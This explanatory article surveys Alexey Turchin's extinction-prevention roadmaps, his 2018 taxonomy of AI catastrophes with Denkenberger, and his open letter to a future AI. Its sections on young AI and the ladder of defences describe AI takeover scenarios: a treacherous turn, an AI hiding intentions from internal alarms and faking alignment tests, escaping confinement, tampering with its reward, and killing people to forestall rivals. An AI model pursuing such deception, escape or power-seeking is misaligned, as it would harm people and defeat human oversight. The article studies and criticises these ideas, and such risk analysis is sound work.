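# Alexey Turchin's catalogues of AI catastrophes and survival strategies

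## Who is Alexey Turchin, and how do his roadmaps for preventing extinction work?

Alexey Turchin is a Russian transhumanist who writes about how humanity might die out and how humanity or individual people might survive. Transhumanists believe that technology can overcome humans' present biological limits. Turchin expects nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong artificial intelligence (AI) to mature within this century, bringing both radically longer lives and new ways to go extinct. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018), he describes himself as vice president of the Foundation Science for Life Extension, founder of the startup Digital Immortality Now, and author of several books and many articles.

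Turchin often writes with others. He wrote a 2018 classification of AI catastrophes with David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters, and two papers on refuges with Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) has fourteen authors, including Turchin and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Outside specialist circles, Turchin is better known for odder projects. The proto.life article *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) profiled him as a man who records data about himself for a future resurrection and writes letters to an AI that does not exist yet.

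Turchin's characteristic format is the map, or roadmap, a chart of all the risks, ideas or plans he can find on one question. He usually orders the entries by time or as a series of fallbacks. Between June and October 2015 he posted at least nine maps on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Their subjects included extinction risks, AI failures, AI safety, life extension and the chance that we live in a simulation.

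A few terms recur in all this work. In the 2018 classification, a global catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or the end of civilisation. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what humans want. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts to act against its makers. A singleton is a single agent, here an AI, that controls the whole world.

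### Why list everything?

Turchin complains that the field has plenty of ideas for preventing extinction but no order among them, so nobody can choose between them or carry them out in the right sequence. Turchin (2015) presented his map of prevention plans on LessWrong in *Roadmap*, and told a reader that its main idea was to escape availability bias, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger hoped that arranging the known proposals would lead them to unexplored ones. They add that discussing a solution does not mean advocating it, which needs saying because the list includes nuclear strikes on AI laboratories.

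To fill the gaps, he offered readers $50 for every new idea he accepted, up to $500. Of the roughly 100 ideas he evaluated for the map, 21 came from this kind of crowdsourcing. He spent twice the prize budget and soon noticed that paying for ideas gave him a reason to reject them, even though he wanted the map to be as inclusive as possible.

### The plan for preventing extinction

The roadmap borrows its structure from fields such as nuclear safety engineering, where people prepare a Plan B in case Plan A fails. Turchin puts the plans that act closest to the cause of the problem first, because that order leaves room for a second attempt. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe. Plan B is to help some people survive if prevention fails. Plan C is to leave records in case nobody survives, so that a later civilisation might learn about humans or even revive them. Plan D contains improbable ideas,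 such as asking aliens for help. Turchin also lists "bad plans" that would make matters worse, including depopulation and deliberate small catastrophes. The plans take effect one after another, but people must prepare them all at the same time.

The map's other axis has five steps, which are much the same for every plan: understand the risk, gather money and support, act with existing technology, act with advanced technology, and reach a civilisation that almost nothing can destroy. Bans and video surveillance belong to the third step. They do less than the fourth step's high-tech measures, but they are cheaper and start sooner, so they protect for longer.

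Plan A is the most elaborate part. Turchin reduces the danger to a meeting of two things, a dangerous technology and a dangerous actor, and prevention means keeping them apart. That gets harder as technology becomes cheaper and the number of actors grows. He sees four main routes:

- International control starts with joint research and treaties, and leads to a "super UN" with high-tech defences.
- Decentralised monitoring has citizens watch one another, as in the writer David Brin's "transparent society".
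- A friendly AI, one whose goals are good for humans, takes over the world and stops every other threat.
- A totalitarian government seizes the planet by war or with a superweapon. Turchin includes this route for completeness and says he does not advocate it.

All four end in nearly the same way, with worldwide surveillance and some form of AI to process the data. Turchin concedes that the best tool for preventing the risk is also the main risk. He also regards the contest over who would hold such power as a major global risk. He prefers international cooperation alongside decentralised monitoring, then a democratic super UN, and later an "AI Nanny", a narrow system that watches for dangers and does not improve itself.

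*Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, his explanation of the first version of the map, puts a number on each plan.

| Plan | Content | Turchin's estimate of success |
|---|---|---|
| A1.1 | International control | 10% |
| A1.2 | Decentralised monitoring | 10% |
| A2 | Friendly AI | 10% |
| A3 | Greater resilience | 1% |
| A4 | Space colonisation | 1% |
| B | Shelters and bunkers | 1% |
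| C and D | Traces for later civilisations; improbable ideas | 0.001% |

By 2018 he had moved resilience and space colonisation into Plan B. He then gave 10 per cent to "some version of Plan A", 1 per cent to Plan B and less than 0.01 per cent to Plan C.

Each figure is the chance that the plan, on its own, would avert an otherwise certain catastrophe. If the plans in the table succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be about 29 per cent. If no two of them ever succeeded in the same scenario, the chance would be the sum of the figures, 33 per cent. Turchin reports a 50 per cent risk by the end of the century and hopes that the most effective plan will cut it by an order of magnitude, which means averting nine catastrophes in ten. The plans could achieve that only if they strongly supported one another, and he hopes for such support but does not estimate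 it.

The percentages are more useful as a ranking than as estimates, and Turchin himself has argued against relying on such numbers. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, he and Denkenberger argue that nobody knows the probability of the most serious risks and that figures alone can mislead. They propose six colours instead, which show how much preventive action a risk needs when its probability is unknown. They rate AI red, nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, and asteroids green.

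### What readers objected to

Most published criticism of the roadmap is in the 2015 LessWrong thread. One reader thought there were probably more unknown risks than known ones, and that Turchin should start from the general ways systems fail, such as escalation or the tragedy of the commons, instead of from a list of familiar dangers. Turchin answered that this might produce a completely different map, but that he did not see how to fix such failures without control over most of the world, which led back to international control. The reader found that need for control extremely dangerous, and Turchin pointed to Brin's idea of monitoring without a hierarchy. This only partly answers the objection, since in 2018 Turchin named weak enforcement against actors who choose secrecy as the main problem of decentralised monitoring.

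The same reader observed that most of the plans would create new risks if they failed. Turchin replied that red boxes on the map already marked some of these risks. Another reader complained that parts of Plan A, such as planetary mining, would merely be nice to have. Turchin said he had added planetary mining for people who fear resource depletion most, and that he did not think it would be useful without nanotechnology.

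Turchin's biggest concession was on dates. The map assumed strong AI would arrive around 2050, and a reader warned that it could come much sooner or later, upsetting everything that depended on that date. Turchin called the point really important and considered using vaguer periods, having already replaced part of the timeline with steps. By 2021 his forecast was vaguer. According to proto.life, he thought an AI attempt to eliminate humanity was unlikely within 100 years but possible within ten.

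A harder objection is that preparing every plan at once can weaken the plan that is supposed to come first. In Turchin's own example of global warming, Plan A is to cut emissions and Plan B is to remove carbon from the air. He admits that open work on Plan B discourages Plan A. He also admits that his plan "has no agent", because it describes what humanity as a whole could do, and humanity is not united.

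### Submarines and islands as a fallback

Turchin's two papers with Green describe a Plan B in detail. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) begins with the American Ohio-class submarine, which carries nuclear missiles and makes its own power, oxygen and fresh water. Without its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tons each, the boat could carry 1,416 tons of supplies. That would last a crew of 155 for 1,827 days, or five years, at 5 kilograms per person per day. But the longest known stay under water is about three months, and five years also seems to be the most a submarine could last without an overhaul in port. Turchin and Green would keep the boat nearly stationary to spare its engines, and load it with spare parts and metal 3D printers.

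They set out the project in stages:

- For $1 million to $100 million, navies could put more women, seeds, books and survival equipment on submarines already in service.
- Converting one retired submarine would cost up to about $1 billion.
- A new, specially designed one would cost $2 billion.
- A fleet of ten would cost $100 billion.

The cost estimates for the later stages are very rough. For a giant "Ark" with thousands of people on board, they give $20 billion in one place and as much as $100 billion in another. They recommend only the early stages, since new technology could make the later ones obsolete before they are finished.

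A submarine crew of 155 might be enough to restart humanity, but it would be too small to be safe in the long term. Groups of around 70 people appear to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the New World. As a rule of thumb in ecology, a population needs 50 fertile individuals to get through a bottleneck and 500 to last. Frozen eggs and sperm would help. Even in the best case, the descendants would need nearly three hundred years to reach a million. Turchin and Green put the chance that a submarine refuge secures human survival at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the catastrophe.

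A submarine must dock eventually, so Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019), look for islands that are remote, fertile and geologically stable, with a harbour, high ground against tsunamis, preferably no airport, and between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants. One of the best of the fifteen candidates they compare is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has about 45 residents at a scientific station, 3,000 sheep and mountains over 1,000 metres high. It has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build ships and leave. People would shelter in the submarine during a short, violent phase such as an asteroid impact, then live on the island during the long contamination afterwards.

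To keep an advanced society going, rather than just a few hundred people alive, they look to larger places such as New Zealand. Later work on pandemics supports that choice. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Australia scored highest at 0.71 on a composite scale from 0 to 1, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58, and data from COVID-19 also showed islands doing relatively well.

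The main published case against refuges, Beckstead (2015), predates both papers. Beckstead pointed out that existing shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. He also argued, as Turchin and Green report, that most catastrophes are either too small for a refuge to matter or too large for it to help. They reply with the example of asteroids. Bodies 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those of 1 kilometre, and bodies of 100 kilometres are 30 times rarer again. If refuges make the difference at 10 kilometres and nothing helps at 100, then about 97 per cent of impacts are too small, 3 per cent fall in the useful range and 0.1 per cent are too large. Refuges would therefore help in the great majority of impacts that threaten extinction. The argument is sound for dangers whose frequency drops steeply with size, but Turchin and Green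 concede that some dangers do not follow this pattern. Refuges are weakest against AI, the one risk that Turchin marks red, and the two class a malicious superintelligence as "always overkill". In the islands paper they are slightly more hopeful, since a hostile AI might not think small remote groups worth the effort of hunting down, though it could change its mind later.

### The ladder of defences against AI

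For AI, then, he needs a separate set of fallbacks. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter meant for a dangerous AI to read, arranges them by level:

- Level 0: prevent the creation of such an AI, or slow it down until better methods exist.
- Level 0.5: block it with a narrow AI, which handles only a limited range of tasks, or with a human upload, a person's mind running as software.
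- Level 1: solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that suit humans, and hand the solution to whoever builds the first one. Turchin calls this the main and most workable approach.
- Level 2: catch the treacherous turn with a protection system inside the AI.
- Level 3: confine the AI in a "box", cut off from the outside world.
- Level 4: send a message to an AI that has already escaped control.

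The last levels have the smallest chance of working, which in his view is why they come last.

A series of safeguards like this offers a great deal of protection if each fails independently. If alignment, the internal alarm and the box each fail one time in five, all three fail together with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But Turchin and Denkenberger give a reason to doubt that calculation. They call alignment and boxing "local" solutions because each protects against one particular AI, not against an AI that somebody else builds. The internal alarm is also local, and a rival team in a hurry may skip all three.

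Say this happens in one case out of ten. Each layer still fails 20 per cent of the time overall if it fails in 11.1 per cent of the remaining cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2), so testing the layers one at a time would show no change. But the chance that all three fail is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1 per cent, nearly thirteen times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would lower it only to 10.0 per cent. Adding instead a layer that works just one time in five, but whose failures are unrelated to the others', would lower it to 8.1 per cent.

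Besides careless rivals, the AI's own intelligence could make several safeguards fail together. An AI clever enough to hide its intentions from an internal alarm could probably also pass the tests meant to show that it is aligned, and might persuade its keepers to let it out of confinement. Plan B has the same problem on a larger scale. Having refuges as different as a bunker, an island and a submarine is useful against a tsunami, but much less so against a superintelligence.

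Turchin writes that defence on many levels suits plans that are "independent", but he explains independence in terms of separate actors with their own funding. Two agencies with separate budgets can still lose to the same AI. The ladder needs layers that a single event cannot remove together. Levels 0 and 0.5 are better here because they apply to every team, although a team working in secret might evade a ban as easily as it skips alignment. The message on level 4 is addressed to any AI, so it does not depend on the AI's builders having taken precautions.

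## How do Turchin and Denkenberger think AI could cause a global catastrophe?

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) describe several dozen ways AI could end civilisation. They thought public debate focused on two dangers, robots taking people's jobs and the paperclip maximiser, and neglected the rest.

Turchin and Denkenberger leave out s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and ordinary accidents such as car crashes. They also withhold some ideas from their list that might help terrorists. They give no probabilities for the separate scenarios, but they expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs hold global power.

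### The two axes

The first axis of their table is the AI's power. They expect AI to become more powerful over time, so an entry's position on this axis also suggests how long people have to prepare.

- Narrow AI is good at particular tasks and cannot improve itself. This level includes the systems of 2018 and the "robotic brains" that Turchin and Denkenberger expected next, in military drones and home robots.
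- Young AI is slightly above human level and already improving itself, but it is not yet superintelligent. It begins as a "seed", which humans probably help to improve. After its treacherous turn it is first "jailed", still under its makers' control, and then "hidden", loose on the internet but too weak to take over the world.
- Mature AI rules the Earth as a singleton and may later spread through the galaxy.

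The second axis is which agent causes the disaster, which indicates whom prevention should target. Humans may cause it by error, by malice or by risking safety for profit. An AI may cause it through a bug or because its goals conflict with ours. Other disasters arise from the interaction between an AI and people, as when the AI misreads a well-meant instruction or obeys a malicious owner. Several agents may together produce a result that none of them wanted, as in an arms race. The last columns list disasters that need no agent. For example, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone because nobody had built an AI able to prevent it.

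| Scenario | Power of the AI | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses cripple infrastructure | Narrow | Human malice or error |
| An AI kills people to forestall rivals | Young | The AI |
| AIs go to war | Young or mature | Several agents |
| An AI misreads a benevolent goal | Mature | The AI and its makers |
| A ruling AI halts | Mature | A fault in the AI |

The agency axis is hard to apply consistently. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a fatal self-driving Uber crash as an example of human error because the safety driver was not watching the road. Later they use the same crash to argue that most accidents have one main cause, this time blaming the AI's poor recognition of pedestrians.

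### Viruses, wars and misread goals

The virus in the first scenario is malware that uses some AI to find security holes, write convincing phishing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. It might fly hacked airliners into nuclear power stations, turn self-driving cars on people or start fires through home wiring. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that an attack on any one of these targets could cause extinction. A global catastrophe would require many viruses at once, or a single military-grade virus that reached almost every computer and was designed to do as much damage as possible. People might then lose electricity, transport and food production at the same time. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help, because narrow AI depends mainly on the humans who use it.

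War between AIs could begin when the owners of an escaped AI launch a second copy to hunt it down, or when two teams create AIs at about the same time. People could die as bystanders, as people in neutral countries would after a nuclear war. They could also become hostages if an AI that doesn't care about humans threatened to kill them all unless a benevolent rival surrendered. Even two benevolent AIs might fight, because neither could be sure of the other's goals. They could exchange source code to prove their goals, but an AI could fake the code it shows.

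The standard example of a misread goal is the "smile maximiser", an AI that fills the universe with printed smiles because its makers told it to increase human happiness and measure its success in smiles. A change in an AI's beliefs could be just as dangerous. An AI that came to believe in an afterlife might kill people to send them to paradise.

If a ruling AI halted, everything it controlled could stop too, including infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs. Worse, its military drones might keep running without supervision.

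### Why young AI matters most

Turchin and Denkenberger consider young AI especially neglected, and Turchin calls it the most dangerous type in his letter to future AI. Its abilities are limited, and it has little time because its owners may switch it off and other teams may finish their own AIs. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would first pursue the same things, such as survival and resources. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a paperclip maximiser, a smile maximiser and a truly benevolent AI would behave almost alike at this stage. The benevolent one might choose a gentler route to power, but only if that did not endanger its success.

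In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger add weapons to the list of things that any self-improving AI would want. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with its owners, states and other AIs, so it needs some means of defeating them. AIs that do not arm themselves lose to those that do, so the survivors become military AIs, whatever their original goals, at least until they win. "Military" here covers any instrument that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, including hacking.

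Killing everyone would remove both the humans who might switch the AI off and the teams who might build its rivals. A young AI has no time to look for a better plan, so it would probably use something crude, such as a simple bioweapon, a computer virus or a nuclear war that it provoked. A more advanced AI with its own nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone. On this account, an AI is most likely to kill people after it becomes able to escape but before it can take over without killing.

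Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a benevolent AI might threaten humanity with a doomsday weapon, even if it had to carry out the threat in 99 per cent of cases. Such a threat is harder to justify than they imply. If it succeeds one time in a hundred and otherwise kills everyone, it is worth making only if the AI values its own victory more than a hundred times as much as a future in which humans survive without that victory. A benevolent AI might value victory that highly if it expected a hostile rival to win otherwise, but it is unlikely to in other circumstances.

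Some also doubt that AIs would converge in this way. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, report an objection by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most possible aeroplane designs have some windows open, but engineers choose the rare design with all of them closed. Similarly, most possible AIs might seek power while the ones people choose to build do not. If progress is gradual, developers can also correct bad behaviour in weaker systems first. Burden and colleagues accept that this weakens the argument but still find it plausible, partly because an AI's ability to deceive might improve suddenly.

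Turchin's own work raises a second difficulty. He and Denkenberger argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that rebels, because it doesn't have to spend effort hiding and fighting. On LessWrong, in *avturchin's shortform*, Turchin adds that an escaped AI must hide, improve itself and gather resources at the same time, and that these tasks interfere with each other. An AI allied with a power-hungry billionaire would do better. If so, the AI most likely to take over the world is one that stays loyal until it is superintelligent, and by then it would no longer be the hurried, clumsy young AI described in the 2018 paper. Until then, its owners' ambitions would be the greater danger.

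### How close would the race be?

The pressure on a young AI depends on how soon a rival appears. Turchin and Denkenberger assume about 100 teams whose successes are spread evenly over two years, so a new AI would appear about once a week. They doubt that a week is long enough for the first AI to test new versions of itself and gain a decisive lead, so they predict several takeoffs at once. In the chapter on military AI, they assume 1,000 teams over one year and get a gap of about eight hours, though they admit that most such teams work on narrow AI.

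The more teams there are, the sooner a second AI is likely to follow the first. If *n* teams each build an AI at a random moment during a period *T*, the average gap between the first and the second is *T*/(*n* + 1). The chance that a second AI appears within *t* days of the first is 1 − (1 − *t*/*T*)ⁿ. The table applies both formulas to the same two years.

| Teams | Average gap between first and second | Chance of a rival within 30 days |
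|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 98% |
| 10 | 66 days | 34% |
| 5 | 122 days | 19% |

Turchin and Denkenberger counted only about ten main players in 2017. With five serious teams, the average gap is four months, and the first AI has an 81 per cent chance of going a full month without a rival. They define a hard takeoff as one that takes weeks or months. If it takes a month, simultaneous takeoffs are nearly certain with 100 teams but unlikely with five. If it takes six months, five teams still give a 76 per cent chance that a rival appears in time. Simultaneous takeoffs are therefore likely only with many teams or a slower takeoff, unless the leaders are much closer together than two years.

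They do have an argument that works for a small number of teams. A team that sees a rival launch its AI may launch its own before it is ready, which would shorten the gap between the launches. They cite the telephone as a precedent, for which two inventors filed patents within two hours of each other. But some races are less close. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies in the American project. A rival can also react only to a launch it knows about, and an escaped AI would have strong reason to hide.

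### Can anyone predict whether an AI will halt?

Turchin and Denkenberger base part of their halting scenario on a theorem by the mathematician Alan Turing. They write that an AI is a computer program, and that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when it will halt.

This overstates what Turing proved. He showed that no tester can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any such tester, someone could write a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. But people can still predict whether many particular programs will stop, such as one that counts to ten and exits or one that repeats the same step forever. Engineers can also write software in restricted forms that let them prove whether it will stop. The theorem also doesn't cover hardware faults, which Turchin and Denkenberger list among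 the possible causes of a halt.

Their practical arguments are better. The number of states a program can be in grows so fast with its complexity that nobody could test them all. An AI that rewrites its own code must repeatedly stop the old version and start a new one, and each change could fail. It might also learn to raise its own reward directly and stop pursuing goals in the outside world. They cite Eurisko, a self-improving program from around 1980 in which one rule tampered with the program's internal measure of value.

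Their "philosophical landmines" are more speculative. For instance, an AI might notice that no observation can prove a goal right, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop. This assumes that an AI must justify a goal before pursuing it, which people seldom do. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is unlikely to halt at a late stage, but they list the risk because so much would depend on a ruling AI that even a brief failure could be fatal.

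### Other ways of dividing the risks

Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy, from 2015, separates dangers that arise before an AI's deployment from those that arise after it. It also separates external causes, which may be deliberate, accidental or environmental, from causes inside the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger regard it as similar to their own table but less detailed. They divide the period after deployment into stages, and add disasters that arise from several agents or from none.

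An overview from 2023 follows Yampolskiy more closely, with four headings that correspond to his causes: malicious use (deliberate), competitive races (environmental), accidents within organisations (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). The four headings are much easier to remember than the 2018 table, but they do not show when each danger might arise.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. The answers lead to six types:

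1. Nobody in particular is responsible.
2. The effect is bigger than the makers expected.
3. The effect is worse than they expected.
4. The makers know about the harm and do not care.
5. Criminals turn the AI into a weapon.
6. States turn the AI into a weapon.

Because the types come from a decision tree, every case should fit one of them. Turchin and Denkenberger's table is not guaranteed to cover every case. Most of its cells are empty, and they do not explain whether an empty cell means that a risk is impossible or that they had not thought of one. This matters because they aim for a full taxonomy and hope to reveal overlooked risks. But as Critch and Russell point out, a scheme can be complete without being useful, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

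Critch and Russell would probably treat the paperclip maximiser and the smile maximiser as one type, since in both cases the makers meant well and the result was worse than they expected. Turchin and Denkenberger keep them apart because the first AI has the wrong goal and the second misinterprets the right one. Critch and Russell's accountability scheme is more useful to a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible, while the stages in the 2018 paper are more useful to someone deciding which safeguards to build first.

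Critch and Russell neither use nor criticise that paper, but they criticise Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. Turchin and Denkenberger partly avoid that assumption by including a column for several agents, which covers an automated economy that gradually pushes humans out. Critch and Russell describe much the same danger in their "production web" story, where automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people.

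### The forecasts and the AI of 2026

The dates in the 2018 paper come mainly from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50 per cent. About a tenth of the researchers expected it as early as 2023. The paper's table dates the singleton to 2100.

Turchin's letter gives a much earlier date for a lesser achievement. He estimated that performance on most AI benchmarks was doubling every year and that AI was five to seven doublings below human level. Counting from 2017, when he posted an early version of the letter, he expected AI that could understand simple language and the context of the outside world between 2022 and 2024. He was right, as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. His method was less sound, because doubling a benchmark score does not represent a fixed gain in intelligence. Turchin also expected progress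 to speed up after that point and perhaps lead soon to AI above human level, which is hard to reconcile with a reference date of 2061. He has since written on LessWrong that AI is "so close and so clearly possible", without giving a year.

The category of narrow AI has held up less well. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger expected superhuman hacking to come from systems that could do little else. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into a well-defended simulated company network without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

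The institute was not testing the 2018 categories, so applying them to its results is a matter of interpretation. These models most closely match a type that Turchin and Denkenberger discuss only briefly, an AI of roughly human-level intelligence that does not improve itself. They expected many of its risks to resemble those of narrow AI, including sophisticated viruses. The models themselves are not narrow, since OpenAI promotes the first of them in *GPT-6 Astra* for legal work as well as programming. Breaking into a network is also not enough to make a model a young AI, which must be improving itself and fighting for its survival.

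The change affects their advice as well as their labels. They thought alignment could do little about narrow AI, but a general model can learn to refuse a criminal's request, and OpenAI's models normally have safeguards against such use. The institute switched those safeguards off for the test, so the results show what the models can do without them.

The test supports only part of the virus scenario. No security team was defending the network, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and breaking into one company is far from disabling most of the world's computers. Still, the skill is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’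 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Turchin has since adapted the virus idea to large models. He writes in his shortform that a runaway agent could not copy a model such as GPT-6 onto ordinary computers, because the model is too big. But the small program that directs the agent could escape alone and use a commercial model over the internet as its "external brain". Such a virus would spread more easily than a complete AI, but the company that runs the model could cut it off, a weakness that the self-contained viruses described in 2018 did not have.

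## Could an open letter persuade a dangerous AI to spare humanity?

Turchin posted the first version of *Message to Any Future AI* in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The letter is the last of his levels of defence, for use on an AI that has already escaped control. He appeals to whatever ultimate goal such an AI already has. For example, he tries to persuade a paperclip maximiser that it will end up with more paperclips if it keeps people alive and treats them well, which would take about a millionth of its resources. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a millionth is 100,000 stars, on which people could live very comfortably.

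Turchin writes mainly for a young AI, which he expects to read what people have written about AI before it reads about unrelated subjects such as flowers. Much of the literature on AI safety describes how an AI could trick its owners, escape and seize the world, and he worries that a naive AI might take this as advice. He adds that an AI that is already benevolent should ignore the letter.

Several LessWrong readers told Turchin that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would think of all his arguments by itself. He replied that the letter had taken him about a year of thought, so an AI thinking a hundred times faster would still need more than three days, a long time in a race against other AIs. The letter also includes promises people have made, which the AI could not work out alone.

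### Five kinds of message

The letter contains around 40 arguments, which fall into five groups:

- Explanations appeal to the AI's practical interests. Its makers may have hidden a circuit breaker that reacts to the first thought of rebellion. They also know what its goals were supposed to be, and they keep its electricity running.
- "Easter eggs" suggest that the AI has the wrong picture of reality. The main one is that it may be in a testing simulation, a simulated world built to see how an AI behaves when it cannot tell whether its surroundings are real.
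- "Philosophical landmines" are puzzles meant to make the AI stop altogether.
- The "AI Elf" is a bargain in which people create the AI and it repays them with kindness.
- Arguments about value try to show that people are worth more to the AI alive than as raw material.

Turchin admits that many of the arguments are weak and hopes that at least one will work. One reader objected that the bad arguments would make the good ones less credible. Turchin answered that if a full-blown paperclip maximiser is coming, people are already doomed and have nothing to lose. But including the weak arguments would still do harm if a shorter letter without them had a better chance of working.

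### Nelson's promise

The main Easter egg comes from a proposal that Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to finish a long calculation, and it will turn the whole Earth into computers to do so. Nelson publicly promised that in the first future he would ask the friendly AI to copy the rogue AI and run the copy in a simulation. He would switch the copy off if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish its calculation if it spared humanity.

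A real rogue AI that had read this promise could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy. This is indexical uncertainty, not knowing which of several identical observers one is. More facts about the world would not help, because the copy would see the same facts.

How seriously the rogue AI should take this possibility depends on how it calculates its chance of being a copy. Suppose a friendly AI arises with probability *p* and runs *N* copies of the rogue AI, and that otherwise one real rogue AI arises. If the rogue AI weights each observer it might be by the probability of the future containing that observer, its chance of being a copy is *pN*/(*pN* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 1 per cent and 1,000 copies, that comes to 91 per cent. But it could instead divide each future's probability equally among the observers in that future. Its chance of being a copy would then be 1 per cent,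 however many copies the friendly AI runs. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

Turchin considers the original plan weak because the rogue AI might not believe that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to ask. His version therefore doesn't require people on Earth to build one. A friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the tests, and he asks any that reads the letter to simulate very large numbers of rogue AIs. Self-improving AIs might also test their own successors this way.

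Turchin adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. If advanced civilisations run a great many simulations of minds like ours, most such minds are simulated, and anyone with such a mind should suspect that theirs is too. Turchin thinks the argument is especially strong for a young AI, because later civilisations would want to study the moment the first AI appeared.

Nelson himself listed several ways his plan could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its makers might program it to assume that its world is real. A LessWrong reader pointed out that a rogue AI could also make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world.

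### Half a per cent against a millionth

Turchin estimates the chance that an AI is in a safety test by multiplying three probabilities. He gives 0.5 to the AI being in a simulation, 0.1 to the simulation being a test of its behaviour, and 0.1 to the test being mainly about whether it is violent towards its creators:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Turchin regards these as minimum figures and concludes that the AI should be willing to use at least 0.5 per cent of its resources to avoid being switched off. Since benevolence would take only a millionth of those resources, he calculates a return of 5,000 to one.

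The division is correct, but the conclusion needs further assumptions. One is that the test rewards benevolence. The 0.5 per cent is the chance that somebody is watching for violence, regardless of what the watcher does next. A researcher who only wanted to know how AIs go wrong might end every run at the same point, whether or not the AI had behaved well.

Good behaviour must also make the AI less likely to be switched off in a test. Let *d* be that reduction in probability, and let *v* be the value to the AI of carrying on inside the simulation, as a fraction of the value of everything it could achieve in the real world. The expected gain is then 0.005 × *d* × *v*, which is more than a millionth only if *d* × *v* is more than 1/5,000. An AI that values simulated paperclips as much as real ones could easily meet this condition, but if it values only real paperclips, *v* is zero and so is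 the gain.

Finally, the letter can persuade an AI only if opposite wagers don't cancel out. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Wagers like Pascal's let a small probability of an enormous gain or loss decide what to do. The usual objection is that an equally improbable god might reward unbelievers. Similarly, a military laboratory might be testing whether its AI completes a mission regardless of casualties. If the AI thought such a test was as likely as Turchin's, with stakes as high, the wager would give it no reason to prefer benevolence.

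Turchin first replies that being in a simulation is not a remote possibility, since on Bostrom's reasoning its probability could be above 0.5 or even 0.99. But that supports only the first of his three factors, and the wager depends just as much on the other two, which are guesses. His second, better reply is that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares people keeps the option of killing them later. This gives almost any AI a reason to wait, but not to spare people forever. Waiting is also risky for the AI as long as people can still switch it off.

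### What are human atoms worth?

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms for something else. Turchin tries to show that the atoms are not worth taking. By his figures, the International Space Station weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes each. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tonnes each, so a station for all of humanity would weigh about 10¹¹ tonnes. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²¹ tonnes and makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. Housing everyone would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter, or about four parts in 100 billion at 50 tonnes each.

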